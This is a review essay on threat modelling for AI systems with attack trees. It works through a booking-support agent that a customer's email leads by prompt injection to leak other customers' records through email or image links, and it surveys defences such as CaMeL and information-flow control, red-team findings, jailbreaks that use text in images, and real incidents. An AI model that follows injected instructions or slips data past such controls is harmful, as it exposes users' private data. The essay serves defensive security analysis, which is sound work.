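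Unlike a sum of costs, this score stays correct if one stolen password serves two branches. But it doesn't combine probabilities, so it can be too high or too low. If an attack needs two independent objectives that each have a 50 per cent chance, both succeed only 25 per cent of the time, but the score takes the lowest value, which is still 50 per cent. The score can also be too low, because ten moderate vectors score no higher than one. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact, so they recommend looking at all the feasible vectors as well as the final score.

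### Stealing the customer records

In the main example, the attacker is a customer with little technical skill who sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. The agent opens the attachment as part of its job. If the model follows the instructions, it looks up other customers' records and sends them out in a single turn.

The agent can send the records out with a command-line program, by email, or in the web address of an image in its Telegram reply. With the image, the developer's app contacts the address automatically to load it. An ordinary link would also work, but only if the developer clicked on it.

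| Controls | Attacker controls the model | Records get out | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the default) | High | High | 9 |
| Network sandbox | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, permitted recipients, cleaned output | High | Low | 3 |

The agent runs its commands in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with no network connection, so the command-line program can't send anything. But the email tool runs outside the sandbox, in OpenClaw's gateway, the program that passes messages between the agent and the outside world. The Telegram reply also leaves through the gateway. The attacker still has two good ways to send data out, so the score doesn't change.

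To close them, the developer has to limit the addresses the agent can write to and remove from its replies any web addresses that might contain data. The risk then falls to 3. The sandbox is still necessary, because without it the agent could send the records from the command line. The sandbox is like the stronger login at the office door, which made no difference until the owner also installed a turnstile.

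The likelihood that the attacker controls the model stays high throughout, because customers' emails are exactly what the agent is supposed to read.

The list of recipients may be harder to write than the score indicates. The agent has to reply to customers, and the attacker is one, so if the list contains every customer's address, the attacker can have the stolen records sent as a reply. The developer could approve each reply before it goes out, or let the agent see only the records of the customer it is answering. The browser also runs outside the sandbox, so the developer would need to restrict it too.

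### Two more threats to the same database

In another tree, a competitor wants to take the booking service offline. The competitor hides instructions in a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. These instructions lead the agent to run an enormous database query. The website and the payment system use the same database, so they stop working too. The risk is 9 by default, but it falls to 3 if the database cuts off long queries, rejects those with a high estimated cost and limits the number of connections.

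The other case has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid command but leaves out the condition that the bookings must be unpaid, so it also cancels the paid ones. Customers receive false cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to refund them. Van hamme and colleagues rate such a mistake by the model as moderately likely and its impact as high, which gives a risk of 6. Giving the agent read-only access to the database reduces the risk to 3.

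That restriction would also prevent the agent from doing what the developer asked. A less drastic option in the paper is for a person to confirm each change before it becomes final.

These controls don't substitute for one another. Read-only access does nothing to stop the theft of customer records, which only requires reading them. The network sandbox doesn't help in either case above, because the agent has to reach the database to be useful.

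### The model is the way in, but the controls are around it

In the customer-data tree, the model is the easy way in, although Schneier predicted that most attacks would go around it. A customer already has permission to email the agent and only needs to write a convincing message. But every control that lowered a score works outside the model, on the database, the outgoing email or the text of the replies. So for this agent, knowing where attackers are likely to get in does not tell the owner where to spend money.

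This follows from the AND node at the root. The owner can lower the risk through either objective, so a model that almost never obeyed a stranger's instructions would also bring the risk of theft down to 3. Van hamme and colleagues don't rely on this because they think current defences can make injection less likely but cannot eliminate it. They cite the tests in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 defences. Newer models resist injection much better, as OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 indicate. An analyst might now rate injection as moderately likely, but that would lower the risk only from 9 to 6.

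Controls around the model also work whatever the cause of the harm. Read-only access protects the bookings from both malicious emails and honest mistakes, while training a model to ignore strangers' instructions does not prevent mistakes.

OpenClaw's own documentation gives similar advice. It describes the choice of model as the first and cheapest layer of defence. To prevent harm the user could not accept, it recommends firm limits on tools, command approval, sandboxing and lists of permitted contacts.

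### The routes that are missing

These trees can't show that the model is the easiest way in, because they include no other way in. According to the paper's appendix, every scenario with an attacker has two objectives, one of which is to manipulate the model. This is true even of the theft of the developer's keys, which are in ordinary files on the workstation that someone could copy without the agent reading anything.

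This has happened to a real user. The security company Hudson Rock found that malware had copied a victim's OpenClaw files, including the gateway access token, the device's private key and the agent's memory files. The malware collected files with certain types and folder names, and had no feature specific to OpenClaw. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that it was probably a variant of Vidar, a ready-made program that criminals have used since 2018.

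A flaw in OpenClaw offered another way around the model. *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, describes how older versions accepted a gateway address from a link and sent the user's token there without asking, and rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10. According to GitLab's advisory, one click was enough. The attacker could then run commands on the victim's computer and change the sandbox and tool settings, switching off some of the controls that reduce the risk of theft to 3.

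Many other flaws were in the software around the model. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 security advisories from 31 January to 15 April. The gateway accounted for 25.7 per cent and the connections to messaging services for 25.3 per cent. Only 2.3 per cent concerned the agent's context window, which is everything the model reads. In 13 cases, OpenClaw checked senders against the list of permitted people using a name that the sender could change.

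The 2.3 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often attackers use prompt injection, because it counts reported flaws rather than attacks, and OpenClaw doesn't accept reports of prompt injection alone as vulnerabilities. One unfixed weakness in the model can also matter more than a hundred fixed flaws. But the advisories show that an attacker had plenty of other places to try.

A fuller tree for the customer records would add a second branch to MATRA's:

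- Steal the customer records (OR)
  - Through the agent (AND)
    - Make the model follow instructions in an email
    - Get the records out
  - Around the model (OR)
    - Copy the database password from the workstation
    - Take over the gateway through a software flaw
    - Break into the booking website

If S is the likelihood of the best route around the model, the likelihood at the root becomes:

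max( min(control the model, get the records out), S )

With all the controls in place, the first part is low, but the total risk is still 6 if S is moderate and 9 if S is high. The score of 3 is therefore the risk of theft through the agent, and it equals the total risk only if the other routes are also unlikely.

The gap may exist because the method draws its techniques from catalogues of attacks on AI. Leaving out malware is easier to justify when the attacker is an unskilled customer than when it is a competitor, who could pay someone to use it. The threat model in OpenClaw's security programme does include exposed keys, file permissions and compromised suppliers.

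MATRA also differs from OpenClaw's programme in assuming that the agent runs commands without asking the user, which could make the default scores too high. According to OpenClaw, the user must by default approve any command that is not on a permitted list. The approval step would interrupt the theft only if database queries were not on the list, and a developer who uses the agent for customer support would probably have put them there.

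Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that a tree can only be as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues allow. They use coarse scales to try to limit the effect of relying on expert judgement for the likelihoods, and say that data from red-team tests could improve the likelihoods. They have tried the method on only one agent, and it doesn't cover privacy-specific threats.

### Designs that contain an injected agent

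In the booking example, the model that reads the email also decides what to do. CaMeL, a design for AI agents, separates these jobs. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of steps. Another model reads the email but has no tools, so its output can supply a name or a date but can't add a step. Software around the two models tracks where each piece of data came from. CaMeL restricts only the agent, so it would not have protected the files the malware copied.

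The separation makes agents less useful. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL with five language models in teams of agents. On 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to its steps before seeing any data. This is a serious limitation for customer support, where the right action often depends on what the customer wrote.

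In another set of tasks, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of prompt injection from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. Older models account for much of the 12.9 per cent. Without CaMeL, 36.1 per cent of the attacks worked on GPT-4.1 and none worked on GPT-5.5, though stronger attacks might have. The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all exploited the boundary between agents. One agent copied text from an untrusted source into its request to another, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. Protecting each agent separately did not prevent this. A modified version that also keeps instructions and data apart between agents stopped every attack, but it lowered completion of the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

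CaMeL did worse in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which tested defences on newly generated attacks. It again had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5 per cent compared with 17.5 per cent for an undefended agent, but it scored only 27.5 per cent for usefulness. PromptArmor, which filters out suspicious text, let 7.5 per cent of attacks through and scored 90 per cent for usefulness. All these rates are multiples of 2.5 per cent, so there may have been only about 40 cases, and the number of successful attacks against the two defences may have differed by only two.

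Information-flow control lets an agent read untrusted text but restricts what it can do afterwards. In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) built a command line that labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may see it. An agent that has read a stranger's email and the customer database can't send anything to an outsider without approval, because the email might have influenced the decision and the data is confidential. This stopped every attack in their tests, even though they assumed the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after reading the malicious text.

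On 17 office tasks, each run three times, agents with this protection completed 88.2 per cent when someone was available to approve blocked actions, compared with 96.1 per cent in a permissive sandbox. With nobody available, they completed 58.8 per cent, compared with 94.1 per cent in the sandbox. Completion fell most on tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data, as the booking agent's work does. The protected agents completed 77.8 per cent of these with an approver and 22.2 per cent without. The loss may be even greater on longer tasks, since *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) calculates that it grows with the number of times an agent has to use a tool.

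The tests also used an ideal approver, which refused every action that an attack had influenced and allowed all the others. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve about 93 per cent of requests and pay less attention as requests accumulate. Their design does reduce requests from 6.7 to 1.2 per completed office task, which gives the developer more reason to read each one.

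## What attackers and red teams have been found to do

The likelihoods in the booking agent's trees are the researchers' judgements, and the prices in the office door example are invented. Records of real attacks would give better values. Red teams, crime investigators and companies that run AI systems each hold some of these records, but each sees only part of what happens.

### Phishing pages, spam and a contest

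At a seminar on the security of machine learning in July 2022, several people from industry remarked that real attackers guess. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) followed up on this remark in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. A gradient is the calculation that shows an attacker which way to change each pixel. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, and found no incidents caused by an adversarial example.

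They then got data from a security company whose model looks for phishing pages, which imitate a real business's website to collect passwords. In July 2022 the model was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, and the company's experts had to check them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at 100 of the others and found that their makers had used simple tricks known for decades, such as cropping, stretching or partly covering a logo.

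Microsoft's red team later said that the 100 pages had evaded the detector. This slightly overstates the result, because the pages went to the experts after the model was uncertain about them. The sample also excludes any page that the model confidently accepted as harmless. A very good adversarial example would have been such a page, so the study was unlikely to find one.

Some phishing detectors identify the brand a page is imitating by its logo. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness* (2024) reports that attackers can defeat these detectors by leaving the logo out.

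The second case is Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries to learn how the filter responds. Every layer combines machine learning with other methods. Deep learning models, which most attack research targets, are most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. A spammer has to get past all four layers, so they belong under an AND node in the attack tree. The verdict also takes time and depends on several layers, so the spammer may learn little from a failure, or may not even know that a model was involved.

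In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-placed team was the first to submit, and the winners were the last. An analyst who measured effort by the number of queries would conclude that the winners' attack took about half as much effort as the third-placed team's, although it may have taken much more.

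Academic papers rarely report what attacks cost. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacking or defending machine learning. Of those, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's own labour.

### Avoiding mathematics is not avoiding the model

People often merge the claim that real attackers avoid complicated mathematics with Schneier's claim that they avoid the model. The phishing pages support the first claim but count against the second. Someone who stretches a logo submits an ordinary web page, but still attacks the model by relying on it to misjudge the page.

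The two claims give four combinations:

| | Through the model | Around the model |
|---|---|---|
| Without complicated mathematics | Stretching a logo, or writing a prompt injection by hand | Stealing a password, or exploiting outdated software |
| With complicated mathematics | Computing a pattern for a pair of glasses | Reconstructing a chatbot's encrypted replies |

Weiss and colleagues found that encrypting replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot hid the words but not the length of each token. An eavesdropper could use those lengths to reconstruct much of the text. The attack didn't exploit a weakness in the model, and only a safer way of sending the replies could stop it.

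Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) adapt the phishing study's title in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, writing that real attackers don't compute gradients, "they prompt engineer". This describes many attacks on language models well, but writing a clever prompt is still an attack on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that jailbreaks written by hand circulate on online forums much more widely than the strings of characters that automated methods produce.

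Attackers can poison a model without using mathematics. In 2016, Twitter users with no special access taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to write racist posts. Raff, Benaroch and Farris point out in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that these users were ordinary people looking for flaws.

Bullwinkel and colleagues think attackers keep to simple methods because most models are easy to jailbreak without more elaborate ones. If they are right, the lack of mathematics in these attacks is a sign that the model is an easy target, which is nearly the opposite of Schneier's prediction. The pattern could also change as models become harder to fool with hand-written prompts, because attackers will then have to work harder on the model or attack other parts of the system.

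The mathematics may not be the main obstacle for attackers. According to a comment that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, the expensive part of a criminal business is building a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious common mark, not computing an adversarial example. Attackers can also do without gradients by making random changes and keeping the best ones, as Nasr and colleagues note in their study of Gmail's file scanner. "Uses gradients" is therefore a poor heading for a branch of an attack tree, because it describes only one of several ways to complete a step.

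### What red teams found from the inside

Evtimov and colleagues found flaws in the way Microsoft's software combined several models. In one example, the first model let through an invalid input it should have rejected, so the later models received data their developers had not planned for. A malicious input could compromise the whole system this way, and even a strange one could make it behave oddly and reveal how it worked.

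This finding doesn't support Schneier, even though the flaw was outside any single model. An attacker could reach the flaw by submitting an input, without a password or a break-in, so this is a model-level route under the sorting rule. The finding is good evidence for testing models together, but little evidence about whether attackers would rather break into the computers.

The researchers also found that attacks rarely succeeded on the first try, even when the attacker knew every software component and all the models' parameters. They suggest that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs. If each independent try has a 10 per cent chance of success, locking the attacker out after three failures limits the total chance to 27 per cent, unless the attacker can open more accounts.

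The attackers in that study were researchers, so the study shows what was possible, not what criminals tried. The same is true of the findings of Microsoft's AI red team, although it tested far more products, covering over 100 in more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024.

One of those operations ended in the theft of private user data and had three steps:

1. The team used prompt injections in languages with little training text to find out which internal functions the system had.
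2. It hid instructions in material that the model would read, which led the model to write a script that used those functions.
3. The system ran the script, which sent out the data.

The team wrote all the prompts by hand. They attacked through the model, but the theft also required a system that would run whatever code the model wrote. These two conditions belong under an AND node, as in the booking agent's tree, so the owner could have stopped the attack by blocking either one.

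Another operation targeted the software around the model, so no improvement to the model would have stopped it. A video-processing service used an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. An attacker could upload a specially made video file that caused the service to send requests to internal systems outsiders cannot normally reach. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

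Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five operations as case studies, and only the one on the video service involved a conventional flaw. In two others, the team got a model to do something its developers had forbidden. For example, one model usually refused dangerous requests in text but often complied when the same kind of request appeared as writing in a picture. The remaining two had no attacker. The team checked how a chatbot treated a user in distress, and whether an image generator drew bosses and secretaries with stereotyped genders.

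Two of these attacks went through the model and one went around it, but that ratio means very little because the team chose the cases to illustrate its advice and gives no count of all its findings by route. A red team's results also depend heavily on what its employer asks it to look for, and this team's assignments have changed. In 2021 it concentrated on the security of applications, and since then it has increasingly tested for harmful content, which usually involves attacking the model.

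### What outsiders can reach

Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). About a third (32.8 per cent) said that outsiders could query their model and see its answers. A quarter (25.1 per cent) gave outsiders no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs. For an outsider, the attack tree of such a system has no direct model-level branch, so the attacker has to start with a computer, a supplier or a person.

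White-box attacks were rarely possible because only 4.1 per cent of participants gave outsiders both the model and a way to submit inputs. A larger share, 34.6 per cent, allowed the access that a black-box attack needs.

The number of queries differed even more from what researchers usually assume. The last two columns of this table show how many queries published attacks needed, according to reviews that Grosse and colleagues used:

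| Queries open to outsiders | Participants | Papers on fooling a model | Papers on copying a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The other 19.1 per cent did not answer. Most companies allowed either very few queries or an unlimited number, while most papers studied the range in between. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against about 24 per cent of these systems, mainly because so many set no limit. Setting a limit would be an inexpensive defence for those companies.

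Research on poisoning shows a similar mismatch with practice. Of 16 papers on reducing a model's accuracy by poisoning, 13 assumed that the attacker could change between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data. Fewer than 11 per cent of participants took that share of their data from public sources, and 30.3 per cent took none. But 48.1 per cent started with someone else's model and trained it further, so an attacker could tamper with that model instead. And 88.8 per cent used open-source code, the kind of dependency through which attackers reached LiteLLM's users.

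Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six types of attack they studied are possible in practice, but that research often assumes too much in the attacker's favor. Their figures describe access rather than attacks, and rely on what participants said about their own systems, which may leave out ways in that they didn't know about. The researchers excluded people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, and in mid-2023 few companies had agents that read strangers' email. The share of systems that take in text from outsiders may be much higher now.

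### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's own report of how they did it:

| Date | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| June | Infected the computer of an engineer on the wallet team, who had found a tampered developer tool through a search engine |
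| September | Offered another engineer a job at an invented company and, after several interviews, sent a coding test that contained malware |
| 20 October | Used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems |
| 29 October | Used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers |

Binance noticed the first infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer worked on and with whom, so these measures blocked one leaf of the attack tree but did not undo what they had gained from it. On 29 October the attackers emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group, but North Korea denies this.

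Nearly all of this is conventional, except for the AI tool. A security expert warns in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that Binance's own AI became part of the attack.

Even the step with the AI tool is hard to classify. If the attackers posed as the engineer and sent it requests, they used it much like a stolen password, and the model did not misread its input. If they planted text for it to find, that was prompt injection. Either way, they started from a computer they already controlled, so the whole route counts as a network route under the sorting rule.

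It is also uncertain how much the tool mattered. In an attack tree, taking over the wallet developers' systems would be an OR node, with the AI tool as one branch and ordinary methods of moving through a company's network as others. Removing the tool would have stopped the theft only if the other branches were too difficult. The attackers had already spent months preparing and had billions of dollars to gain, so they would probably have tried those branches.

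The victim wrote the report, which weakens it as evidence. A company that has lost billions has reason to stress how elaborate the attack was. But the report also includes embarrassing details, such as the engineer's search for a new job, and Binance said the theft "should not have happened".

### Counting incidents

Counting many incidents by how the attacker got in would give better evidence than a few well-known cases, but public collections are difficult to use for this. For example, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), an entry about AI that protected 5.4 million users from scams. A simple count of entries would include this defence among the attacks.

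An incident's label can depend on who describes it. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, emphasizes employees who let AI write their code, while Constantin's headline attributes the theft to a fake job interview. Readers could reasonably classify the theft under either AI or deceiving employees.

The share of attacks that use network routes also depends on what counts as one attack. Of six attacks reported in 2026 (the two on LiteLLM, the malicious Mistral package, the malware that copied an OpenClaw user's files, the Binance theft and the copying of Claude that Anthropic disclosed in February), five began with ordinary software, a stolen credential or a deceived employee, and one mainly used the model's normal service. The ratio is therefore five to one in favour of network routes. If each of the three companies that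 Anthropic accused counts separately, the ratio is five to three. If each fraudulent account counts, it is 5 to 24,000. The six are also all cases that became public, so none of these ratios is a reliable estimate for attacks in general.

A useful tally would therefore record every step of an incident, including how the attacker first got in, whether a model made a mistake and whether the attack needed that mistake. It would also separate real attacks from tests and from flaws that nobody had exploited.

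### Attacks that nobody records

Some attacks are much easier to notice than others. A thief who uses a stolen password may appear in the login records, while a fooled model just gives a wrong answer, as models often do without being attacked. Suppose 100 break-ins and 100 model-level attacks take place, and investigators recognise half of the break-ins but only 5 per cent of the model-level attacks. The record will show 50 break-ins and 5 model-level attacks, although the two were equally common.

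Nobody knows the real percentages. Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they would be to notice an attack, but the answers clustered so evenly around 50 that the researchers could not use them. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove the claim in their title, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", and they call for forensic methods that could show whether someone had computed an adversarial example.

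Research on phishing emails has a similar problem. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, covers messages that passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. These messages could be studied only because recipients had recognised and reported them. The sample would therefore miss emails that also fooled their recipients, which did the most harm.

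Other distortions in the evidence make attacks on the model seem more prominent. Journalists and researchers have more reason to write about a new trick against AI than about another stolen password, and a break-in at an AI company may be classed as ordinary cybercrime. Red teams also work under limits that criminals ignore. An employer is unlikely to let its testers bribe or threaten a colleague, so these methods seldom appear in their results. RAND's 2022 study had a similar gap because it left out attacks inside the military's own network.

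The evidence is also old. Apruzzese and colleagues used phishing data from four months before the release of ChatGPT, when few companies had an assistant that a stranger's email could mislead. The lack of attacks on such assistants in those years shows mainly that there was little to attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the finding to argue that gradient attacks are impractical against software that detects network intruders. That may well be true, since outsiders cannot normally query such software, but the citation adds no new observations of attackers.

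How often attackers target the model affects whether hardening it is worthwhile. Raff and colleagues compare a normal model with a robust one that resists attacks but makes more ordinary mistakes. Let A be the normal model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack fools the normal model and that the robust one does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, the two models are equally good when:

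z = A × p

When accuracy is 95 per cent and attacks make up 1 per cent of inputs, the robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies have no immediate need for one, especially since training it can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

But the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If attacks are really 10 per cent of inputs and the company has noticed only a tenth of them, the acceptable loss rises to 9.5 points. If attacks are 1 per cent of inputs but each successful one costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, it rises to about 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs may differ by far more than tenfold. For example, a bank can often recover a loan it approved by mistake, but not one whose money a criminal has already moved abroad.

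## Where attack trees mislead

Better records of real attacks would give an analyst better leaf values, but they wouldn't supply a branch that the analyst never thought of.

### Missing branches

Schneier admitted in 1999 that the author of a tree may always have forgotten an attack. At an OR node, this error works in only one direction:

true cost = min(calculated cost, cost of the cheapest missing branch)

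Omitting a route from the tree can make a system look safer than it is, but never less safe. Suppose the owner of the office door has spent $60,500 on the stronger login, the guard and the hardened model, and calculates that the cheapest attack now costs $8,100. The only purely physical route in that tree is following an employee in. Shostack's sample tree for entering a building also includes the windows, the walls, the roof and a neighbouring tenant's entrance. If a burglar can break a window for $100, the true cost at the root is $100, the same as before the owner spent anything.

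Forgetting a step at an AND node has the opposite effect and makes an attack look easier than it is. In the Gmail test, for example, an analyst who considered only the trick that fooled Magika would have missed that the attacker also had to remove ".pdf" from the file's name.

Shostack points out that nobody can know how many branches a node should have, so an analyst can't tell when a tree is finished. Someone listing ways to open a safe without the combination may never think of pouring liquid nitrogen on the metal and hitting it with a hammer. The trees for the booking agent had a similar gap, since every attack in them went through the model.

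Two analysts who work separately can at least estimate how much they have missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one finds 12 attacks, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is:

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together the analysts have found 14 attacks, so about one is missing. This estimate assumes that their searches are independent and that all attacks are equally easy to find. Two machine-learning researchers would probably both overlook the window, and because their lists would closely match, the tree would look complete.

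A group of analysts may find it easier to collect attacks than to arrange them in a tree. Shostack describes a team that gathered threats to US elections by reading, brainstorming and doing its own research. The team tried to sort the threats into a tree as a group but failed, and individual members did the sorting instead.

People sometimes leave attacks out of a tree because they can't do anything about them. A company that rents GPUs may have no control over their error correction, so it may leave out memory attacks. Schneier suggests using a tree to list a system's security assumptions, such as that nobody has bribed PGP's programmers. The company could keep memory attacks in its tree, mark protection against them as an assumption, and ask its supplier about it.

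### Guessed values

With a turnstile and a stronger login in place, the two cheapest ways through the office door were estimated to be following an employee in, at $4,000, and wearing the printed glasses, at $5,000. Suppose the true costs are $4,800 for following an employee and $4,500 for the glasses, which makes the glasses the cheapest route. An owner who trusts the estimates might hire the guard for $40,000, expecting to raise the cost at the root from $4,000 to $5,000. The true cost at the root would stay at $4,500, because this guard ignores odd glasses.

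How large the errors must be depends on the gap between the two estimates. If one route appears to cost r times as much as another, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of k, the true order can be the reverse when:

k² > r

For the door, r is 1.25, so errors of about 12 per cent in opposite directions are enough to reverse the ranking. In the PGP example, breaking a cipher appeared to cost 5,000 times as much as the cheapest attack, so both estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 70. Schneier's conclusion about PGP therefore holds even though the prices are guesses, but the estimated costs of different routes into an AI system are often much closer together.

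Giving each leaf a range instead of a single number shows which comparisons are too close to call. If every estimate could be wrong by 25 per cent in either direction, the ranges are:

| Route | Lowest cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an employee in | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Wear the glasses | $3,750 | $6,250 |
| Add a false employee | $6,075 | $10,125 |

Either of the first two attacks could be the cheapest, but the third could not, because it costs at least $6,075 and following an employee in costs at most $5,000. The owner can conclude that strengthening the login further would not help at present, but can't tell whether to spend money on the entrance or the model.

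The ranges are also guesses, and an analyst who is wrong about a price may be wrong about its range too. Model-level leaves usually need wider ranges than leaves for ordinary break-ins, which RAND's experts were much more certain about.

A coarse scale hides small errors. If "moderate" covers everything from $1,000 to $10,000, all the estimates for the first two routes are moderate, and the analyst makes no false claim about their order. But the scale also hides real progress, such as raising the cost at the root from $1,600 to $4,000. And a small error near the boundary between two ratings can change the result a lot. In the scoring method for the booking agent, moving one likelihood from moderate to high can raise the risk from 6 to 9.

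Picking the lowest of many estimates introduces another error. Suppose ten routes each truly cost $5,000, and each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between $4,000 and $6,000. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest of the ten, which becomes the value of the root, will average about $4,180. This makes the system look less safe than it is, while a missing branch makes it look safer, and an analyst has no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

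### Experiments with analysts

According to *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling* (2023), confidence in a tree depends heavily on the expertise of the people who built it. Researchers have therefore tested whether drawing trees helps people find threats, and whether readers understand them.

The main comparison is between attack trees and misuse cases, which are diagrams that show the harmful things someone could do with a system. Students in experiments by Opdahl and Sindre found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases. In *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, Karpati and colleagues repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplaces and saw the same tendency. But Mbaka and Tuma (2024) note in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* that the difference among practitioners was not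 statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The misuse cases tended to reveal threats from earlier stages of development, which is a reason to use both methods.

An attack tree can help people find more threats and still leave many unfound. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) reviews tests of STRIDE and of LINDDUN, a method for finding privacy threats. With both methods, people identified threats that were largely correct but missed many others. LINDDUN includes a catalogue of ready-made threat trees, so its result suggests that even good trees don't prevent omissions.

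The evidence that people can read trees is stronger. Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees*, gave 25 people a short training video and a test, then repeated the experiment in a classroom with 49 others, mostly engineering students. These are the average scores out of 1, where the researchers considered 0.6 sufficient:

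| Task | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Know the rules of the notation | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Understand an example tree | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Extend a tree | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Participants found it harder to extend a tree than to understand one. The first group had to use an online drawing tool and the second worked on paper, which may explain part of the difference between the groups. Neither test measured whether people could think of attacks missing from the tree.

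Schiele and Gadyatskaya tested 102 students, 49 of whom had little background in computer science. These students did not differ significantly from the other 53 in how well they used attack-defence trees or what they thought of them. When the students drew trees for scenarios they chose, the two groups' trees were similar in size and quality. An earlier study by Lallie and colleagues found that people with a computer science background did much better, but it tested fault trees and attack graphs.

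These results suggest that a manager or a receptionist can help review the attack tree for an AI system, and the receptionist may well be the one who points out that an attacker could get in through the window. They don't show that someone can draw a good tree for a system they don't understand. Sonderen (2019) says in *A Manual for Attack Trees* that designing a tree requires detailed knowledge of both the method and the system.

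### Order and state

An attack tree lists the actions in a route, and a sequential AND node can put them in order, but the tree doesn't show what the system is doing when the attacker acts. For example, the booking agent may be able to leak much more if it has already opened the customer database when it reads a malicious email.

Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, a paper from November, examine this problem in machines that several models control together. Their example is a simplified self-driving car with six states: stopped, accelerating, keeping its lane, decelerating, passing and parking. The car uses different models in different states. In each state, the attacker chooses an action and tries to fool the models into taking it, which works with probability α. If the attempt fails, the car behaves normally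 and may take that action anyway, with probability P. The total probability of the action is therefore:

α + (1 − α) × P

Suppose the attacker wants the car to stop while it is keeping its lane. They can first make it decelerate or first make it park. In an invented example, these are the total probabilities:

| First step | Chance of the first step | Chance that the car then stops | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
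| Make it decelerate | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Make it park | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

The attacker should try to make the car park, although that first step is less likely to work than making it decelerate. Suppose the manufacturer then improves a model that the car uses only when parking, and the 0.6 falls to 0.4. The parking route drops to 0.16, so the attacker should make the car decelerate instead. Improving the parking model has changed the best attack on a car that is keeping its lane, even though the car still keeps its lane in the same way.

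A tree can represent these two routes as AND nodes, but it becomes unwieldy when the attacker can try again. Suppose the car drives on after a failed attempt to make it decelerate and stop, whereas any failure on the parking route makes the passenger take over. Ten independent attempts, each with a 0.18 probability of success, give the attacker an 86 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so the deceleration route is better for the attacker even with the original figures. To include every possible sequence of attempts and outcomes, the analyst would have to redraw much of the tree after each failure.

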